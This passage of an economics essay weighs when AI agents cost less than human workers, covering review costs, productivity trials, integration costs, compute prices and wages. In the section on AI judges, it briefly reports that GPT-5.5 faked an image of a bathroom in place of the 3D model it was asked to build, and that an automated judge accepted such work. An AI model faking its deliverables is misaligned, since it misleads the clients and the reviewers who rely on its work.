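| Task length | Success, constant failure rate | Success, Weibull with *k* = 0.6 | Cost relative to a person, constant rate | Cost relative to a person, Weibull |
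|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 82% | 28% | 32% |
| 4 hours | 71% | 63% | 37% | 41% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 50% | 52% | 52% |
| 16 hours | 25% | 35% | 104% | 74% |
| 40 hours | 3% | 16% | 832% | 161% |

The agent stops being worthwhile when tasks reach a little under 16 hours with a constant failure rate, or about 24 hours on the Weibull curve. Without any review, these limits would be about 53 and 188 hours, so having to review every failed attempt is the main barrier to using the agent for longer tasks.

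The retry costs are too optimistic because they assume that attempts at the same task succeed or fail independently. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a finding that when METR ran an agent several times on the same task, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If the runs were independent, the figure would be about 60%. Suppose an agent always succeeds on half of a firm's $400 tasks and never on the other half. A second attempt after a failure would then always fail too, so allowing one would raise the expected cost per task from $304 to $356. With independent attempts, it would lower the cost to $256.

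Such differences between tasks also weaken the evidence that failure rates decline as a task goes on. Zhao shows that the curve Hamilton found could arise even if each task had a constant failure rate, provided some tasks were harder than others. A manager can use the curve to predict how many of a mixed batch of tasks an agent will complete, but not to judge whether an agent halfway through a task has become more reliable.

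Checking the work partway through may be more useful than retrying it. Zhao gave a small open model chains of 48 calculations, each using the previous answer, and found that it made many more mistakes in the second half. When the model restarted from the correct 24th answer, its error rate returned to about the level of a short task. In the table above, splitting a 16-hour task into four separately checked pieces would lower its cost from 74–104% of the human cost to around 40%. That works only if the task divides cleanly and reviewing the four pieces takes no longer than reviewing the whole.

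A firm that wants to stop reviewing an agent's work altogether needs very high reliability, and the data are least informative at that level. If an agent completes eight-hour tasks half the time, a constant failure rate implies that it would complete seven-minute tasks 99% of the time. On the Weibull curve, it would reach 99% only on tasks of about 25 seconds. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, and Ord notes that it can give a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Nobody has tested agents on enough very easy tasks to show which curve is right at high reliability.

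Length doesn't predict difficulty in every kind of work, either. The Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on Remote Labor Index projects that had taken freelancers longer. The agents still can't transcribe music, which is fairly quick for a professional, but they finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. A firm in these fields has to measure its own *p* for each kind of task.

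### Trials with software developers

People often work alongside AI and correct it as they go. The best-known experiment on whether this saves time is METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), though it is now mainly of historical interest. In it, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to be done with or without access to AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. A firm that relied on its employees' impressions could have paid for tools that slowed them down.

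METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why the results are unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had kept tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. The trial therefore missed much of the work where AI helps most. For the tasks that were included, METR (2026) estimated that AI shortened the work by 18% for developers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, though both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have slowed developers down. METR thinks the true saving was probably larger.

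A pilot in November 2026 avoided the problem by giving everybody AI and the same task, speeding up a program that trains a model. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Better models evidently save their users time, at least on this task, but the pilot didn't measure the total time saved by using AI, because nobody worked without it.

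Time saved in writing code can also be spent on reviewing it. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools at different dates. Coding became more productive, but the firms' software output did not rise in proportion. The cost of review, *r*, rose after firms adopted AI agents, because reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes.

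### Can AI check AI?

If review is the main expense, firms can try to automate that as well. This works best when a computer can recognise a good result, for instance by running a program against a set of tests. If such a check is free and complete, *r* falls to zero, and in the $400 example the AI needs to succeed only 1% of the time. But few checks are complete. The firms in Chen and Stratton's data presumably had automated tests, and people still had to review the code.

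AI is also good at catching visible mistakes. Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its documents before submitting them, which removed the black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs. Together with other instructions, this raised the model's win rate by five percentage points. On the Remote Labor Index, the evaluators had a second agent criticise each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the critic was satisfied or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety found that this improved the results. Such review raises both *p* and *a*.

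AI has been much less reliable at deciding whether finished work is acceptable. The Center built an automated judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators about the success rate of older models. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people accepted 8.3%. At least half of the work it approved was therefore unacceptable to the human evaluators. In one case, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom it was supposed to model in 3D. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software and inspect it, which current agents do poorly. The automated grader for GDPval came closer to human judgement. It agreed with experts 66% of the time, but the experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time.

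Even an automated check that lets some bad work through can save money if a person reviews only the work it accepts. Suppose the AI succeeds at the $400 task 15% of the time, and a check costing another $4 passes all the good results and rejects five out of six bad ones. A person then has to review only 29% of the attempts, and the expected cost falls from $444 to $377, which is less than the $400 a person would cost. The saving shrinks if the check also rejects good work, because the firm then pays someone to redo a task the AI had done properly.

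## When is it worth a firm's money to build and install an AI system?

When an AI system is cheaper than a worker on each task, the firm still has to recover the cost of integrating it. The minimum viable scale is the yearly volume of work at which the firm breaks even, and below that volume people are cheaper.

If *F* is the integration cost, *s* the saving on each task and *A* the present value of receiving one dollar a year for as long as the system lasts, the minimum viable scale in tasks per year is

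*F*/(*s* × *A*)

For a system that lasts five years, at a discount rate of 5%, *A* is about 4.33. The $200,000 system in the earlier example saves $84 a task, so it must handle about 550 tasks a year to break even. If longer reviews cut the saving to $24 a task, it must handle about 1,900.

### An estimate for the whole US economy

Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, made the first full estimate of how much exposed work passes this test. They chose computer vision because researchers could already predict the cost of reaching a given accuracy. Their prices date from 2022 and 2023, so the percentages are out of date, but later work still relies on their method and many of their cost figures.

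The researchers sorted through the nearly 20,000 task descriptions in O\*NET by hand and identified 420 tasks that image recognition could take over, such as checking that trays contain the required items. They left out tasks such as driving, where the vision system would need a lot of other machinery.

They then surveyed people who knew each job, asking for the highest error rate a worker could have and still be considered qualified. The AI system had to meet the same standard. They collected about nine answers per task, and the average task required 92% accuracy.

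The cost of a system that lasts five years is

engineering + data + training + Σ [(upkeep + new data)/1.05ᵗ + (running + retraining)/(1.05 × 1.22)ᵗ]

where *t* runs from 0 to 4. The 1.05 is the discount rate, and the 1.22 reflects an assumption that computing gets about 22% cheaper each year.

| Cost | What Svanberg and colleagues assumed |
|---|---|
| Engineering | $1,765,000 for a six-month project |
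| Upkeep | $242,840 a year |
| Data | From nothing to about $21 for each labelled image, depending on the task |
| Training and retraining | Rented computing at $0.34 an hour, with the system retrained once a year |
| Running | One hour of the same computing for each hour of human work replaced |

The engineering cost is almost entirely pay for six IBM engineers, at $40,000 a month each, and four of the client's own. Svanberg and colleagues took this cost from a single project, which forecast demand and did not involve images, and applied it to every task. This is weak evidence for one of the assumptions that most affect the result.

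The amount of data needed rises steeply with the accuracy required. In their formula, halving the permitted error rate multiplies the number of labelled images needed by about 320. The formula is least certain for the roughly 40% of tasks that required more than 95% accuracy, because nobody had measured costs at that level.

### The bakery

Svanberg and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small bakery whose five bakers earn $48,000 each. Checking the quality of ingredients makes up about 6% of a baker's work, so a camera that could spot spoiled food would save the bakery roughly $14,000 a year. On the assumptions above, running the system would cost about $240 a year, less than 2% of the cost of the labour it replaced.

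The system would still lose money, because five years of savings are worth about $65,000 today, while engineering and upkeep alone cost nearly $2.9 million. A bakery would need about 220 bakers for the savings to cover those costs, even if data and computing were free.

In a "bare-bones" version, a general model already does most of the job, data and computing are free, and two engineers set the system up in six months. This version costs $165,000 to install and $122,840 a year to maintain, or about $720,000 over five years. Maintenance alone costs more than eight times what the bakery would save, so the bakery would lose money even if installation were free. The minimum viable scale falls to about 55 bakers.

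### How much work was worth automating

Vision tasks accounted for 1.6% of workers' pay in the US economy outside farming. If each firm built its own systems, 23% of that pay, or about 0.4% of all pay, was for tasks worth automating. The share of vision-task pay rose to 49% at bare-bones costs, and to 88% if a single system could do each task for the whole economy.

Few firms were large enough to justify building their own AI system. A firm with 5,000 employees, larger than 99.9% of US firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. Even a firm the size of Walmart would have left 15% of that work to people.

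Cheaper systems would expand the range of tasks worth automating only gradually, because each further drop in cost adds smaller firms and tasks that take up less of a worker's time. Svanberg and colleagues simulated falling costs from 2022 onwards. When costs fell by 50% a year, tasks accounting for half of the pay for AI-exposed work were worth automating by 2026, but people were still cheaper for some tasks in 2042. When costs fell by 10% a year, the share was still below half in 2042.

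They concluded that job losses would be gradual. In the fastest simulation, firms automated 6–8% of the exposed pay a year at the peak, whereas about 11% of all private-sector jobs disappeared each year between 2017 and 2019. That comparison is only partly reassuring because it leaves out the initial 23%, which they expected to cause a significant shock as firms caught up. Ordinary job losses also come with new openings, often in the same occupation, but a worker whose task has been automated everywhere may not find one.

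Including costs also did little to improve predictions of who would lose their job. The vision measures explained 10.9% of the variation in unemployment risk between occupations from 2010 to 2020, and an older measure that ignored costs explained 10.7%. This is a weak test because firms had automated little vision work by then, but it gives no strong reason to trust the model's forecasts.

### Letting AI do part of the task

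The 2024 estimate assumed that AI either replaces the worker on a task or isn't used at all. In a March 2026 paper, Li and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the 2024 estimate, assumed instead that firms can choose how accurate a system to pay for. This allows partial automation, in which a firm buys a cheaper system to do part of a task and has people do the rest.

To work out how much labour an imperfect system saves, they measured how much uncertainty it removes. Suppose an inspector has to decide which of 16 equally likely defects a part has. Each yes-or-no question halves the possibilities, so the inspector needs four. An AI system that narrows the list to two leaves only one question, and on this view it has done three quarters of the work. People make mistakes as well, so the result only has to be as certain as a typical worker's. The general formula is

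share of labour saved = (*U*₀ − *U*ₐ)/(*U*₀ − *U*ₕ)

where *U*₀ is the uncertainty before anyone looks at the image, *U*ₐ is what remains after the AI has looked, and *U*ₕ is what remains after a typical worker has. The technical measures of uncertainty here are entropy and cross-entropy.

The formula rests on psychology experiments, many involving choices that took seconds, in which people took longer to choose when there was more uncertainty to resolve. A radiologist who gets a shortlist of two diagnoses may still examine the whole scan, so the AI may save much less than the formula implies. Li and colleagues themselves cite an experiment in which AI predictions did not always make radiologists more accurate.

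They estimated the cost of accuracy by training a vision model under 80 combinations of data, model size and number of categories. Their results imply steeply diminishing returns:

| Number of categories | Labour saved by a small system | Labour saved with four times the data and 100 times the training computation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 91% |
| 500 | 35% | 75% |

Whether the larger system is worth buying depends on how much work there is. If a firm spends $100,000 a year on sorting images into two categories, the larger system saves it about $11,000 more than the small one. If the upgrade costs more than that, the firm should keep the small system and let people handle the remaining 20% of the work. A firm that spends $10 million a year would save about $1.1 million by upgrading, and might then automate the task completely.

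For firms that build their own systems, partial automation is often the cheapest choice. Li and colleagues estimate that about 11% of the pay for visual work is worth automating, with 8.4 percentage points coming from partial automation and 2.4 from full automation. More than 99.99% of firms would automate nothing, because nearly all firms are small.

The result is very different when firms share systems. The share worth replacing would be 96.7% if one system served each narrowly defined industry, and 99.6%, nearly all of it through full automation, if one system served the whole economy. In Li and colleagues' model, partial automation is the usual outcome only when a single firm bears the cost of development, although they describe it as often the long-run outcome. A supplier with thousands of customers can afford to develop a system accurate enough to replace the worker on the task.

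Even vision systems shared across the whole economy would replace work that earns less than 4% of total US pay, though the effect varies by job. With systems shared across an industry, AI could take over about 24% of the working time of airport security screeners, who mostly sort images into a few categories, and about 6% for zoologists, who may have to tell more than 250 species apart.

### Why 11% and 23% are not comparable

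The firm-level estimates of 23% in 2024 and 11% in 2026 come from two studies that measured different things, so the lower figure does not mean that automation became less attractive.

| | Svanberg and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as automated | All the pay for a task, if AI can profitably replace the worker on it | Only the labour that AI saves |
| Share of what | All pay for vision tasks | Pay for the visual part of those tasks |
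| Partial automation | Left out | Included |
| Accuracy required | The worst that an employer would accept | That of a typical worker |
| Engineering cost | $1.765 million, plus $242,840 a year | $2.14 million, plus $295,000 a year |

Including partial automation should raise the estimate, while requiring higher accuracy and assuming a higher engineering cost should lower it. The higher engineering cost is the cost of the same IBM project adjusted for inflation, so it isn't new evidence of what projects cost in 2026. It also doesn't account for general AI models that need little or no training for a new task.

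### What if the firm can simply buy the AI?

Those general models are the main reason to doubt that the results carry over to language work. A firm that wants AI to summarise contracts can open an account with a supplier and pay by the token, without collecting data or training a model. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tested off-the-shelf models on the kind of task that researchers pay people to do in online experiments. The best models got 82.5% right at an average cost of under 25 cents a task, and a cheaper one got 78% right for 3 cents.

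A supplier can spread the cost of a model over many customers, so that each pays very little of it. For the bakery, a ready-made inspection service at $300 a month would cost $3,600 a year, compared with roughly $14,000 of labour. The bakery would then have to turn the time saved into money, which would be hard because each of five bakers would save less than two and a half hours a week.

Svanberg and colleagues anticipated this argument. Their estimates already assumed that a firm would start from a general model and adapt it. They also expected language models to transfer to new settings better than vision models do, but thought firms would still have to train them on specialised knowledge, such as details of their products. That training is now often unnecessary, because a firm can give a model its product catalogue to consult.

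They had other doubts about AI sold as a service, since suppliers have to win customers one at a time and firms may not want to share their data. But they found that most of the benefit of sharing systems would come from those that served a single industry, so a supplier would not need to cover the whole economy.

AI can also write much of the software that connects a model to a firm's other systems. In TechTarget's *Is AI really cheaper than human workers?*, the legal software company Litera reports that AI now writes nearly 70% of its production code. An engineer still has to review and approve every line, so the cost of engineering falls by less than 70%.

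Even if engineering costs fell sharply, small firms would still be too small to justify building their own systems. In the 2024 model, cutting those costs by 80% raised the share of pay for vision tasks that was worth automating from 23% to at most 33%. If AI cut the cost of a bare-bones system by the same proportion, the bakery would need 11 bakers instead of 55 to justify building one, but it has only five.

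Buying a service therefore helps a small firm much more than cheaper programming does. But it spreads only the supplier's costs. For each customer,

integration cost = supplier's development cost/number of customers + customer's own installation cost

If 1,000 firms share a $3 million system, each pays $3,000. A firm that also spends $50,000 of staff time installing it has a total cost of $53,000, and another 1,000 customers would reduce that by only $1,500. *The last mile problem in AI*, a Brookings article by some of the researchers behind the 2024 study, points out that whichever cost falls most slowly ends up limiting adoption. For AI bought as a service, that is probably the customer's installation cost.

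### What the customer still has to do

*The Enterprise AI Playbook* (Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence on these costs. It draws on interviews with the executives and project leaders responsible for 51 successful AI projects at 41 organisations. Of their answers about what had been hardest to fix, 77% concerned managing change, data quality or redesigning procedures. Interviewees consistently described the technology as the easiest part.

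One of the projects was at a logistics company that receives more than 100,000 repair invoices a year by email, fax and telephone. Seven employees did nothing but process them. Before AI could take over, the company had to go through its 750 invoice templates, most of which turned out to be repetitive. Experienced staff checked thousands of the system's outputs on top of their normal work and explained each mistake. The company's president reviewed progress every week.

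At the US average of $54 an hour, seven full-time employees cost nearly $800,000 a year, so this company could afford a lot of preparation. A firm with one invoice clerk has about a seventh as much to save. It would have fewer templates to sort out but would still need someone to connect the system to its accounts and test it.

Failed projects add to the cost of adopting AI. In 61% of the cases Pereira and colleagues studied, the organisation had already failed with AI, and they note that the successful project's accounts never include the cost of that failure. Because they studied only successes, their sample cannot show how often firms spend the money and get nothing for it. They also cite earlier research which found that firms spend up to $10 on things like retraining and reorganisation for every dollar they invest in tangible technology. Factories faced similar costs when they switched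 to electricity.

Surveys of firms point to the same obstacles:

- RSM, an accounting and consulting firm, asked businesses in 2026 what was holding back their use of AI. The most common answer was data quality (34%), followed by security and privacy (30%), connecting AI to old systems (28%) and a lack of skills (28%).
- PYMNTS (2026), a news and research company, found that more than seven in ten executives blamed constraints inside their own firm more than the technology. Only 11% named the technology's functionality and accuracy as the main problem. Nearly half mentioned unclear ownership of procedures.
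- In financial services, RSM Canada found that security and privacy came first, at 33%, and suggested that regulation may make such problems worse.

These surveys record managers' complaints but don't measure what the problems would cost to fix, and consultants have an interest in describing problems they are paid to solve. Pereira and colleagues give some reasons to think the obstacles are manageable. Security requirements did not stop any of the projects they studied. Messy data did not prevent success either, because language models could do much of the cleaning. In 42% of the projects, the firm could have switched to another AI model with no difference, so it had no need to pay for a specialised one.

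Similar projects took weeks at some organisations and years at others, a difference Pereira and colleagues attribute to management and existing procedures. AI can help to document a procedure or tidy a database, but it can't make two departments agree on who is responsible for an invoice. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) reports that eight in ten respondents said AI had made them more productive, but 37% said it had contributed to their organisation's profits, essentially the same share as a year earlier. Organisational obstacles may help to explain this gap, because an employee can start using a chatbot in minutes, but a firm usually has to change how it works before the time saved improves its finances.

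Some of the costs recur. Litera has to keep paying engineers to review code because a missed clause in a legal document could make it liable. Its chief technology officer told TechTarget that training also has to continue because the tools change too quickly for one course to be enough.

When a firm does a task only occasionally, the cost of integrating an AI system can outweigh the savings. TechTarget describes a drinks distributor that considered using AI to cut the time needed to set up a new customer from two weeks to less than half a day. The project would have cost about as much as three years' pay for the team that already did the work, and the company kept the team. The story comes from a software support company that advised on the decision, so it may be one-sided, but the arithmetic is plausible. Over five years, at a 5% discount rate, the system would have had to save about 70%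 of the team's cost every year, after upkeep, to break even. If the distributor expected to replace the software after three years, even eliminating the whole team would not have covered the cost.

### Robots

Installation is just as large a part of the cost of automating physical work. According to EVS Robot's *How Much Does a Cobot Cost?* (2026), the arm of a collaborative robot, designed to work alongside people, costs $25,000 to $60,000. A working installation costs $40,000 to $150,000 because the buyer also needs a controller, tools for the arm, cameras, integration and staff training. For larger industrial robots, *Industrial Robot Integration* estimates that the arm and its controller make up only 25–35% of the total cost, so even a free robot would cut the total by about a third at most. Standard Bots' *How much do robots cost* estimates that support costs another 10–15% of the purchase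 price each year. EVS and Standard Bots both sell robots, so they have little reason to exaggerate these costs. Better AI could make a robot easier to program and let it handle more varied objects, but the factory would still have to buy the grippers and safety equipment.

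## Will AI keep getting cheaper, or will a shortage of computing power keep workers competitive?

AI is already cheap to run on many tasks, and the cost of reaching a given level of performance is falling quickly. But some analysts expect demand for computing power to outgrow supply and raise its price, perhaps enough that people stay cheaper than AI for much of the work they do now.

### How fast the price is falling

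In *The plunging price of thought*, Emberson and Roodman (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of AI in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculate that it has fallen four times as fast as the price of DNA sequencing and 18 times as fast as the price of lithium batteries.

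Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, cites a more extreme case from the same research. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level science exam. In mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, roughly 725 times less. The price fell about 80-fold a year, which is far from typical.

Other measurements are lower, mostly because they measure something different.

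| Source | What it measures | Fall in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Emberson and Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a given test score | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of reaching a given score with the best-value models | 5- to 10-fold |
| Zhu | Posted price per token, adjusted for the model's quality | About twofold |
| Zhu | Posted price of the same model over time | About 10% |
| Zhu | Price per completed task | None |

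*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) used prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Its figure is well below an earlier estimate of a 10- to 1,000-fold fall a year, partly because that estimate tracked the price per token and left out the growing number of tokens that models use. The fall was also uneven, with the cost of the highest scores on the GPQA Diamond benchmark dropping 31-fold a year and that of the lowest only 1.7-fold.

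*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) covers posted prices for 3,208 models, including many that a careful buyer would avoid. The 10% figure shows how little a firm gains if it keeps using the same model. To get the larger savings, it has to switch models, and the interviews by Pereira and colleagues suggest that many firms can do this easily.

The estimates above that adjust for quality all rely on test scores, which may overstate how capable cheap models are. When Zhu removed tests whose questions might have leaked into the models' training, the estimated rate of decline changed by two thirds. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) adds that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to score higher on tests than their general ability warrants. The cost of doing real work to the same standard is therefore probably falling by less than 13-fold a year.

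The decline does have technical causes. Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold fall each year to better algorithms, more than to better chips or competition. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. Each GPT-5.2 token cost roughly three times as much, but the total cost still fell by about two thirds.

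### Why bills rise anyway

A firm that always buys the best model doesn't get these savings. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the newest frontier models rose between 3- and 18-fold a year, because the models were bigger and did more reasoning before answering. Zhu found that token use grew faster than token prices fell, so the price of a completed task stopped falling. Some list prices have also risen. The investor Tunguz (2026) reports that Google's have tripled each year, and that the price of OpenAI's flagship model fell for a while and then rose again.

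Longer tasks also raise the cost of using AI. *The Economics of Intelligence* (Flight, 2026) argues that computing needs grow with the square of a task's complexity, because an agent must reread everything it has done so far at each step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the agent reads 55,000 tokens over ten steps and about 5 million over a hundred, or 92 times as many. In practice, providers store text that a model has already processed and charge less for reusing it. In METR's data, at least, AI was no less competitive on longer tasks.

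A new ability can therefore start out expensive and become cheaper. Epoch AI imagines an AI that can build a complicated piece of software for $50,000. If the cost fell tenfold a year, it would be $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. If a person would charge $10,000 for the same work, the AI would become cheaper than the person after a little over eight months. If the cost halved each year, as in Zhu's index, that would take about two years and four months.

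### The argument that scarce computing will stop automation

Citadel Securities (2026), a large trading firm, argued in February that automation would limit itself. It was responding to a widely read scenario in which AI causes an economic crisis. The firm has money at stake in the markets that such scenarios move, and its note carries a disclaimer that it isn't investment research.

According to the note, replacing office workers would take orders of magnitude more computing than people use today. Rapid automation would increase demand for computing, which would raise its marginal cost (the cost of one more unit). For any task where the marginal cost of computing exceeded that of labour, "substitution will not occur".

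In a small hypothetical economy, people do 1,000 hours of work a day that AI could also do. Lawyers do 200 of those hours at $100 an hour, accountants do 300 at $60, and clerks do 500 at $30. Each hour of this work would take AI the same amount of computing, which costs the data centre $5 to provide.

| Hours of work the computing can do | Price of computing per hour of work | Hours left to people |
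|---|---|---|
| 100 | $100 | 900 |
| 400 | $60 | 600 |
| 700 | $30 | 300 |
| 1,100 | $5 | 0 |

If there is enough computing for 400 hours of work, law firms buy the first 200 hours and accountancy firms buy the rest. The price settles at $60, because accountancy firms would keep their accountants at a higher price and would want more computing than there is at a lower one. No firm would pay $60 to replace a clerk who costs $30, so automation stops at 400 hours.

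But the limit lasts only as long as the supply of computing stays the same. If capacity tripled, it could do 1,200 hours of work, which is more than the economy has, and the price would drop to $5. A model that needed a third of the computing for the same work would have the same effect without new chips. The price would stay up only if new uses of computing grew as fast as supply and efficiency combined.

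Computing prices could also rise a long way before AI cost as much as a human worker. If agents complete software tasks for 3% of the human cost, as in the reanalysis of METR's data, computing would have to become about 33 times as expensive for the costs to match. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that an hour's debugging would cost $1 to $10 with GPT-5 and $50 to $100 with an engineer, so GPT-5's price could rise at least fivefold before it cost as much as the engineer. Checking and failed attempts add to AI's cost and reduce that margin.

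### How much computing there will be

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of a given size is growing 3.4-fold a year. Token use has been growing about tenfold a year. Epoch AI therefore expects tokens from large models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller models. This partly supports Citadel Securities, since it implies the best models will cost more.

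Efficiency gains close much of this gap. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for the same performance to a third each year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate, 3.4 times the capacity could do about ten times as much work of a given quality. Providers also managed to supply the tenfold growth in tokens, probably by relying on smaller and more efficient models.

More recent figures support this. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing power. Raw computing power understates the growth because running agents also depends heavily on memory and communication between chips. However, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not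 statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models. An agent running around the clock works 168 hours a week, as many as 4.2 people with 40-hour weeks. Even if agents worked no faster than people, the frontier estimate would equal the hours of about 140 million to 720 million full-time workers, compared with roughly 160 million workers in the United States.

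These figures are upper limits, because AI companies also need memory for training models and running chatbots, and many agents would do work that nobody was paid for before. The frontier estimate is well below the world's workforce of more than three billion, but it is large enough that a shortage of computing power can't by itself rule out mass unemployment among office workers in rich countries.

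Reaching these numbers depends on several things that are in short supply:

- **Chips.** An entry from March in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins a chip's parts together, as the bottlenecks in 2025. Flight (2026), in *Infl-AI-tion Risks*, reported that memory prices had risen 660% since January 2025. Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, but output can respond quickly. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the computing power of the Google-designed chips that Broadcom shipped doubled.
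- **Power.** Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts AI's electricity use at tens of gigawatts, comparable to that of New York state.
- **Money.** Investment in AI infrastructure reached 1.4% of US GDP in early 2026, up from 0.7%. If the share doubled three more times, it would exceed 11%. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Beyond that point they have to draw on savings or outside investors to keep expanding.

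Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* concluded in 2025 that growth could probably continue until 2030. It lists a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely causes of a slowdown. Any of these could leave computing power scarce for years, which would slow automation most where AI needs a lot of computing to replace an hour of work.

### What comparative advantage leaves for people

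In the invented economy, clerks kept their jobs even though AI could do the work, because the computing was worth more elsewhere. This is an example of comparative advantage, a principle economists usually apply to trade between countries. The economist Noah Smith applied it to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). As long as computing is limited, using it for one task means not using it for another, so people can have work even if AI is better at everything.

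Suppose an hour on a chip can either do ten hours of a bookkeeper's work or earn $1,000 in drug research. Using it for bookkeeping gives up $1,000 of research, or $100 for each hour of the bookkeeper's work. Hiring a bookkeeper at $40 an hour is cheaper, even though the chip works ten times as fast.

The same calculation sets a ceiling on the bookkeeper's pay:

highest competitive labour cost per hour = value of an hour on a chip ÷ hours of human work it replaces

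If chips become so plentiful that the best remaining use of another one earns only $100 an hour, the most the bookkeeper can charge and still compete with AI falls to $10 an hour. If that use earns $50, the limit is $5, which is below the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. Employers could not legally hire the bookkeeper at that wage, so the bookkeeper would be unemployed rather than poorly paid.

In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), Yale economist Pascual Restrepo models an economy in which computing can eventually do all economically valuable work. He divides that work into bottleneck work, which is essential to growth, and supplementary work, which isn't. Because growth depends on bottleneck work, the economy automates all of it as computing expands, but people may keep doing some supplementary work. Their wages then approach the value of the computing needed to replace them.

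In a simplified version, let *Q* be the amount of computing, *L* the hours that people work and *k* the computing needed to reproduce an hour of human work. Total output is then

*Y* = *a*(*Q* + *kL*)

where *a* is the output from one unit of computing. An hour of work earns *ak*, and labour's share of income is *kL*/(*Q* + *kL*). If computing can do as much work as everyone put together, labour gets half of all income. If it can do 99 times as much, labour gets 1%, and output would fall by only 1% if everybody stopped working, which explains the paper's title.

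In this model, wages level off at *ak* rather than falling to zero, while the economy keeps growing and nearly all the gains go to the owners of computing. Whether *ak* is a good wage depends on how much computing it takes to do a person's job, which differs between occupations.

Anton Korinek, a co-author of the 2030 scenarios described earlier, is less reassuring about wages. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), he and Donghyun Suh model wages as the outcome of a race between automation and capital accumulation. If there are always enough complex tasks that machines can't yet do, wages may rise forever. If machines can eventually do every task, wages collapse, and they can start to fall before then if automation outpaces investment.

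Their model also suggests that physical scarcity can hurt workers, since wages may fall further when growth runs into a shortage of something nobody can make more of, such as land. Smith similarly concedes that if data centres outbid people for energy, comparative advantage will not guarantee anyone a decent living. Citadel Securities treats limited energy as a protection for workers, but that holds only while the shortage raises the cost of AI more than the cost of living.

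### Are today's prices too low to last?

Workers would be more competitive than they look if AI companies were selling below cost. *The Drugs Are Taking Hold* (2025), a blog post, compares the industry to a drug dealer who gives away the first dose and charges more once the customer is addicted. Tunguz also thinks that OpenAI subsidised its flagship model for a time.

Whether a price is below cost depends on which costs it has to cover. An AI company can make a profit on every token and still lose money overall, because it spends heavily on training the next model. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI earns a gross margin of about 50% on its GPT models, which would mean customers pay twice what it costs to run them. Flat-rate subscriptions are more likely to lose money, since a heavy user can consume far more computing than the monthly fee covers.

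Subsidies from the leading AI companies are unlikely to explain most of the decline in prices, because prices for open-weight models have fallen too. Any company with the hardware can download and run these models, so competing hosts can't charge much above cost, and they have little reason to charge below it for long. Gundlach and colleagues based their estimate of threefold algorithmic progress on these falling prices.

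They also limit how far those companies can raise prices. In May, the open model Kimi K2.6 cost $4 per million output tokens, less than a seventh of the price of GPT-5.5. Epoch AI believes Kimi's developer sells it at close to cost, and rates the model about as capable as GPT-5 was in August 2025. A firm that found GPT-5.5 too expensive could therefore switch to Kimi K2.6 and accept roughly the quality available nine months earlier.

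Even a large increase in the price of computing would leave AI cheaper for most tasks. The $120 task from the first section used $6 of computing and $30 of review, and the system cost $200,000 to install.

| Price of computing | Cost per task with AI | Saving per task | Tasks needed to repay $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | $36 | $84 | about 2,400 |
| 3 times as high | $48 | $72 | about 2,800 |
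| 10 times as high | $90 | $30 | about 6,700 |
| 15 times as high | $120 | $0 | never |

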